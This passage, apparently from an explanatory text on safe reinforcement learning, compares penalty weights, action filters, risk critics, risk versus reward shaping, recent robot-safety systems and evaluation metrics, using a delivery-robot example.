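η(x) = J(x) − λ·g(R(x) − D), where g(z) = max(0, z)².

The function *g* squares any excess over the threshold and is zero for policies within the threshold. The number λ sets the weight of the penalty.

Suppose policy A has an expected return of 10 and a risk of 0.3, policy B has an expected return of 8 and a risk of 0.05, and the risk threshold D is 0.1. A exceeds the threshold by 0.2, so its penalty is 0.04λ. B has no penalty. At λ = 10, A scores 9.6 and B scores 8, so the algorithm chooses A even though its risk is three times the threshold. B scores higher than A only when λ exceeds 50.

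Even a larger λ does not fully enforce the threshold. If the risk is a probability of failure, the robot can mix A and B by choosing one at random for each run. Each extra 0.01 of risk then adds 0.08 to the expected return, while the squared penalty is almost zero just above the threshold, so the best mixture exceeds the threshold by 4/λ. Its risk is 0.14 at λ = 100 and 0.11 at λ = 400.

Many algorithms adjust the weight during training instead. They subtract λ(R − D) without squaring it, and after each round they raise λ if the risk was above D and lower it if the risk was below. With this penalty, A and B tie at λ = 8. Below 8 the algorithm picks A, whose excess of 0.2 pushes λ up. Above 8 it picks B, whose margin of 0.05 brings λ down a quarter as fast. In the long run, it uses A in one round out of five, for an average risk of exactly 0.1 and an average return of 8.4. But an engineer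 who stops training in a round that uses A will deploy a policy whose risk is over the limit. Neural network policies change more gradually but can swing around the limit in the same way.

Roy and colleagues also found that an automatic weight can grow so large that it destabilises training if the agent takes a long time to discover a required behaviour. They therefore scale all the weights, including the main task's, to add up to 1. Several hard constraints could then leave the main task with almost no weight, so they also propose treating success at the task as a constraint of its own.

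### Filters

A filter checks each action the policy proposes just before the robot carries it out. It doesn't change the policy, so the company could add one to its existing robot without retraining, and a new correction from the site manager would take effect immediately.

Robots controlled by large neural networks often generate several candidate actions and carry out the one that a scoring model rates highest, even if every candidate is dangerous. *BOKBO* (Singh, Happi and colleagues, 2026) adds a filter that predicts whether the chosen action will cause a violation, usually by pressing too hard on something, and blocks the action if the prediction is above a threshold set on held-out data. In simulated pick-and-place tasks, the proportion of executed actions that caused violations fell from 8.6% to 3.1%, and the robot still acted in 80% of cases. Task success rose from 68% to 71%.

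The method comes with a statistical guarantee, but a simple threshold chosen on held-out data, without a guarantee, did almost as well, with 3.4% violations at 79% coverage. The choice of risk score mattered more. The robot's confidence in its action and the disagreement among its candidates were almost unrelated to violations. Both mainly reflected how much random noise the researchers had added to generate the candidates.

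The violation rate also depended on how a violation was defined. With a single force limit of 50 newtons, 92% of the expert demonstrations with butter counted as unsafe, and the overall violation rate was 45%. Singh and colleagues then used expert demonstrations to set a separate limit for each task, and the overall rate dropped to 8.6%. They recommend at least 25 demonstrations per task.

A filter's threshold applies to one decision, but a site manager usually thinks about the risk of a whole run. If the robot makes 100 decisions per run and the filter allows a 1% risk each time, the risk for the run can reach 63%. To keep that risk below 1%, the filter would have to block any action with a risk above about 0.01%.

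A filter also needs a safe alternative to the blocked action. Stopping is safe for a robot arm above a table, but not for a car in the fast lane. Lin, Moothedath and Borkar (2026), in *Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control*, train an emergency controller alongside the regular one. The regular controller minimises the average running cost, while the emergency controller maximises the chance of staying in a set of safe states over a long period. If this chance shrinks by a factor Λ at each step, maximising it means bringing Λ as close to 1 as possible. Even at Λ = 0.999, the chance of staying safe for 1,000 steps is only 37%. During training, Lin and colleagues assume that the regular controller takes the worst action available, so the protection does not depend on that controller choosing safe actions.

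Frequent overrides can disrupt a policy that is still learning. In *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026), a method that switched abruptly to a safe controller gradually became unstable in training. The data came partly from the learning policy and partly from the safe controller, and the paper attributes the instability to sudden jumps in that data.

### The 2019 risk critic

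Di Castro and colleagues wanted an algorithm that would work with almost any curve *f* in their definition of risk, R(x) = E[ f(B − J(x)) ]. They use three neural networks: an actor that chooses actions, a value critic that estimates J(x), and a risk critic that estimates R(x).

A buffer stores the recent rewards. When it is full, the algorithm computes their discounted sum, the return B. It then subtracts the value critic's estimate from B and applies *f* to the difference. This gives one sample of the risk, and the risk critic learns to predict the average of these samples. If the predicted risk is above D, the penalty pushes the actor towards safer behaviour.

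Value networks usually learn from the next reward plus their own estimate for the next state, rather than from the full return. This is called bootstrapping, and it works because the expected total is the expected next reward plus the expected rest. Most choices of *f* do not add up this way. If *f* is the square root and a run falls 9 points short in its first half and 16 in its second, the score for the run is √25 = 5, but the scores for the halves add up to 3 + 4 = 7. The risk critic therefore learns from complete simulated returns, which takes longer and gives noisier estimates.

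The variance is one exception, and Geibel and Wysotzki's probability of failure is another, because it has its own recursion. If the site manager's corrected function is a probability of falling, the company can use bootstrapping and doesn't need the 2019 architecture.

Di Castro and colleagues also tried to make the architecture smaller. One option removes the value critic by replacing J(x) with a single average over all states. The resulting error shrank as the discount factor approached 1. Another option replaces the risk critic in the penalty with the score of a single run, so that g(R − D) becomes g(f(B − J) − D).

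The paper contradicts itself about the single-run version. It claims in one section that this version "does not reduce the agent performance", but reports a "clear deterioration" in both reward and violations in its experiment on 50 grid layouts. The second statement is more plausible, because using a single run changes the objective. Suppose *f* is 1 for a failed run and 0 otherwise. With D = 0.1, a failed run has a penalty of 0.9²λ = 0.81λ and a successful run has none. The average penalty is 0.81λ times the probability of failure, so the threshold becomes a fixed penalty per failure. At λ = 10, policy A scores 7.57 and policy B scores 7.60, which reverses the earlier choice. A policy with a risk of 0.05 is also penalized, although it is within the limit.

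### The grid-world tests

The main experiments used a 20-by-25 grid. The agent started in the upper left corner and had to reach the lower left corner. Mines were most common near the left edge, where up to a fifth of the cells contained one, and became rarer towards the right. The agent could take the short route through the mines or a longer one around them. It sometimes moved in a random direction.

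A detour of ten columns to the right and back adds 20 steps. With a discount factor of 0.9, this reduces the discounted reward for reaching the target to about an eighth of what it would be without the detour.

Di Castro and colleagues compared three curves that ignore better-than-expected returns: the square of the shortfall, the shortfall itself and its square root. For each curve, they trained the agent 50 times for 1,000 episodes, with D = 0.1 and λ = 10. The square root limited violations most effectively, but they warn that such an aggressive penalty can lower the success rate.

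The comparison of violations may not be fair, because the rescaled thresholds that Di Castro and colleagues recommend (0.32 for the square root and 0.01 for the square) are not equally strict. Suppose a policy falls 1 point short in a tenth of its runs and doesn't fall short in the rest. Its risk is 0.1 under all three curves. That is well within the limit for the square root, exactly at the limit for the plain shortfall and ten times the limit for the square. Any policy that meets the rescaled limit for the square also meets the other two. If the researchers rescaled D in this way, the square root would have the fewest violations even if the agent behaved identically under all three curves.

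None of the three curves came from data. The tests did not use the bump that Di Castro and colleagues fitted to the gambling problem, so the 2019 paper contains no evidence that a fitted risk function leads to better policies than a standard one.

### How risk shaping differs from reward shaping

The name "risk shaping" suggests a similarity to reward shaping, but errors have very different consequences in the two methods. The best-known form of reward shaping gives each state a potential Φ(s), such as minus the distance to the goal, and adds this bonus to the reward for moving from *s* to *s′*:

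F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Suppose the depot has a potential of −3, the end of a run has a potential of 0, and there is no discounting. A route through a place with potential −1 earns bonuses of 2 and 1. If the designer wrongly gives that place a potential of −7, the bonuses are −4 and 7. The bonuses add up to 3 in both cases, as they would on any other route. With discounting, the discounted sum is also the same for every route.

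Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that these bonuses never change which policies are best, and that any other kind can, unless the designer knows more about the environment. According to *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026), the ranking of policies stays the same even if the potential is wrong, as long as every final state has a potential of zero.

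The proof does not cover behaviour during training. In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) trained agents to cross a small grid with a line of lava. The share of early training episodes that ended in the lava rose from 22.5% without shaping to 53.3% with a potential based on straight-line distance to the goal. Because final states must have a potential of zero, stepping into the lava halfway along earned a bonus of about 0.5, while the best step towards the goal earned about 0.12. The bonuses still cancel out over a whole episode, but an inexperienced agent responds to the immediate bonus.

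Unlike an error in a potential, which wastes training time, an error in the risk function makes the task specification wrong, because the risk limit determines which policies are allowed. Suppose a mistaken correction gives policy A a risk of 0.08 instead of 0.3. A then meets the limit and is chosen for its return of 10, and further training only makes the robot better at following it. If the mistake instead raises policy B's risk to 0.12, the limit rules out both policies.

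An engineer could also use the risk score as a potential, but this would not enforce a limit, since potentials can't change which policies are best. Khabibullaev and Dandekar lowered the potential next to the lava. Learning was no faster, and 56.3% of early episodes ended in the lava.

*Residual-Guided Lightweight Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Aware Trajectory Selection* (Wu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how much bad risk information can increase collisions. The system chooses among 12 possible paths for a car by combining a learned preference with a predicted collision risk. With correct risk features, the chosen paths had a collision rate of 0.098%. When the researchers swapped the features between scenes, the rate rose to 0.234%, almost as high as the 0.249% with the features set to zero. The test was limited because the other vehicles followed recorded paths and could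 not react. The risk features also feed into the rest of the prediction system, so the increase doesn't come from the risk ranking alone.

### Two recent systems

In *Skill-based Safe Reinforcement Learning with Risk Planning* (Zhang and Guo, 2025), a simulated robot chooses among skills, each a sequence of ten actions. A predictor trained on demonstrations estimates the probability that a skill will lead to a violation. Before each decision, the algorithm samples 512 skills, keeps the 64 with the lowest predicted risk and samples new ones similar to those. It does this six times and then uses a skill from the final group. It retrains the predictor after every episode so that the estimates reflect the robot's new behaviour.

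The researchers compared methods by dividing the average reward per step by the number of violations across a million training steps. The table shows these ratios multiplied by 1,000.

| Method | Ant | Cheetah | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill planning | 23.54 | 173.72 | 8.86 | 0.72 |
| Recovery RL, which switches to a backup policy | 13.12 | 146.30 | 7.10 | 0.71 |
| SMBPO, which penalises predicted failures | 28.68 | 147.00 | 5.74 | 0.69 |
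| CPQ, which penalises unsafe actions | 11.80 | 92.25 | 6.21 | 0.38 |

Skill planning has the highest ratio for three of the four robots, although its lead for the humanoid is negligible. The results are averages over only three runs.

*SafeDojo* (2026) trains a robot arm inside a world model, a neural network that generates video of what would happen after each action. One network scores the imagined frames for progress on the task, and another predicts the probability that the arm touches an obstacle at each step. The algorithm keeps the progress and safety scores separate and adjusts the weight of the safety score during training. The safety score for a run is the average of its 16 highest contact probabilities, with a limit of 0.2.

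On a benchmark with obstacles near the target, the arm completed 53.25% of tasks without a collision using SafeDojo, compared with 45.00% using SafeVLA, the best earlier method. With obstacles farther away, in positions not used in training, the two methods were nearly equal, at 49.62% and 49.50%. On real robots, SafeDojo completed 70% of attempts safely, though the number of trials was small.

In a test on one task, the starting weight for safety mattered more than the automatic adjustment. Holding the weight constant lowered safe success only from 48% to 46%. But safe success was 38% with a starting weight of 0.1, 58% with 0.2 and 26% with 0.6. Training lasted at most 100 updates, which left little time for the adjustment to correct a bad starting weight. The designer therefore still has to choose a number by hand, even with automatic adjustment.

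The final policy had an average predicted safety score of 0.101, well within the budget, but the researchers warn that this does not establish safety in deployment. The budget is also loose enough that a run with three steps of certain contact and no other risk meets it, since that run scores 3/16, or about 0.19.

### When the new policy leaves the old data behind

The engineer fitted the risk function to the robot's old behaviour, but using the function changes that behaviour, for example by sending the robot through the yard instead of over the ramp. A function learned from one machine's demonstrations may also be wrong for a machine with different brakes.

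Optimisation makes such errors worse. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) explains that a planner compares many actions and tends to pick those with the most favourable predictions, including those that are favourable by mistake. Suppose that 512 skills all have a true risk of 10% and that the predictor's errors have a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the lowest of the 512 predictions will be about 1%, so a planner that picks this skill will underestimate its risk by a factor of about ten.

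*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that this kind of problem is hard to rule out. If the set of possible policies is large enough, a learned model of the environment will rank some pair of policies in the wrong order, unless it ranks all of them correctly or treats them all as equal. An earlier theorem proves the same for reward functions, and it also covers learned cost functions, which have the same mathematical form. An expert's approval of a few dozen cases therefore can't guarantee the right choice among all policies, though the theorems don't show that an algorithm will find the misranked pair or that the harm will be large.

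Real violations can reveal an error in the learned cost function without correcting it. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) gives an example with two actions. The safe action has a reward and cost of 0, and the unsafe action has a reward and cost of 1. No cost is allowed, but the harm was missing from the training data, so the learned cost of both actions is 0. The agent chooses the unsafe action, and the algorithm raises the weight of the cost after each real violation. This has no effect because the weight multiplies a learned cost of zero, so the engineer has to correct the cost function itself.

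The typical warning sign is that violations rise while predicted risk stays low. Suppose the delivery robot makes 1,000 deliveries in the month after the company installs the corrected function.

| Route | Runs in the old logs | Runs this month | Falls predicted | Falls observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ramp | 2,000 | 200 | 2 | 2 |
| Yard | 40 | 800 | 3 | 12 |
| Total | 2,040 | 1,000 | 5 | 14 |

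If the predictions were right, 14 or more falls would occur in fewer than one month in 1,000. The breakdown by route shows that the problem is in the yard. Even if none of the 40 old yard runs had a fall, the fall rate there could still have been as high as about 7%, so there was little evidence for the low prediction.

The company could have noticed the danger before the first fall, because the share of runs through the yard had risen from 2% to 80%. This early sign is especially useful when failures are too rare to count. An alarm set at 12 or more falls per month would go off by chance in only about one month in 180.

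### When to refit and when to ask the expert again

The engineer should refit the function when failures exceed the predictions by more than chance would explain, or when the robot spends much of its time in states that are rare in the logs. The engineer should also recheck the filter's threshold after retraining the policy. The guarantee in Singh and colleagues' method assumes that new decisions resemble those used to set the threshold, and a retrained policy may make very different ones.

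More data will correct the function's estimate of a hazard that it includes but underestimates, such as falls in the yard, but won't add a hazard that nobody has defined as harm. *Towards Safe World Models* recommends separating these cases so that engineers don't blame the model for a missing safety objective. If the robot starts blocking a fire exit, the company has to ask the site manager whether this counts as a failure and how serious it is. The manager should also review the function when working conditions change, for example when the company stops sending the porter on frosty mornings.

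Refitting the risk function can erase earlier corrections. The old logs still contain the frosty runs on which the porter steadied the robot, so a new fit to the same data would bring back the low risk estimate for frost. The engineer should exclude those runs or reapply the manager's estimates after every fit. The old ramp data should also stay in the training set, because a robot that avoids the ramp collects no new data about it.

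A filter creates a similar gap in the data. If it blocks every action with a high predicted risk, the company never learns whether those actions are dangerous, and excessive caution can persist for years. Controlled tests of some blocked actions, like the one proposed for the frosty ramp, would provide the missing data.

### Violation rate and success rate

Di Castro and colleagues measure safety by the violation rate, the fraction of cases in which the agent breaks the risk limit. They also report the success rate, because an agent can meet a limit by doing nothing. For example, a delivery robot that stays in the depot never falls, and its return has zero variance because it is the same every time.

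Such results occur in real experiments. In Khabibullaev and Dandekar's lava task, some agents received a badly designed bonus that rewarded every move towards the goal without penalizing moves back. Only 7.7% of their early episodes ended in the lava, the lowest rate of any method. But none of these agents learned the task, because they went back and forth collecting the bonus. In Zhang and Guo's comparison, CPQ had relatively few violations but ended with a very low reward.

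Dividing reward by violations does not solve the problem, because a method that halves both its reward and its violations keeps the same ratio. SMBPO has the highest ratio for the ant robot, although Zhang and Guo say it failed to learn a good policy there.

SafeDojo's main measure, safe success, counts only tasks completed without a collision. This prevents an idle robot from scoring well, but a higher score can come from completing more tasks or from colliding less often. The last column below, calculated from the other two, separates these two kinds of improvement.

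| Method | Tasks completed | Completed without a collision | Share of completed tasks with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of safe demonstrations | 52.12% | 39.00% | 25% |
| AEGIS, a safety filter | 32.38% | 28.50% | 12% |
| SafeVLA | 54.25% | 45.00% | 17% |
| SafeDojo | 64.50% | 53.25% | 17% |

SafeDojo has the highest safe success because it completes more tasks. Collisions occur in about the same share of its completed tasks as of SafeVLA's. The filter has the lowest share but completes only half as many tasks as SafeDojo. These figures leave out collisions in failed attempts, which can injure someone just as badly, so a company choosing between the systems would also need the collision rate over all attempts.
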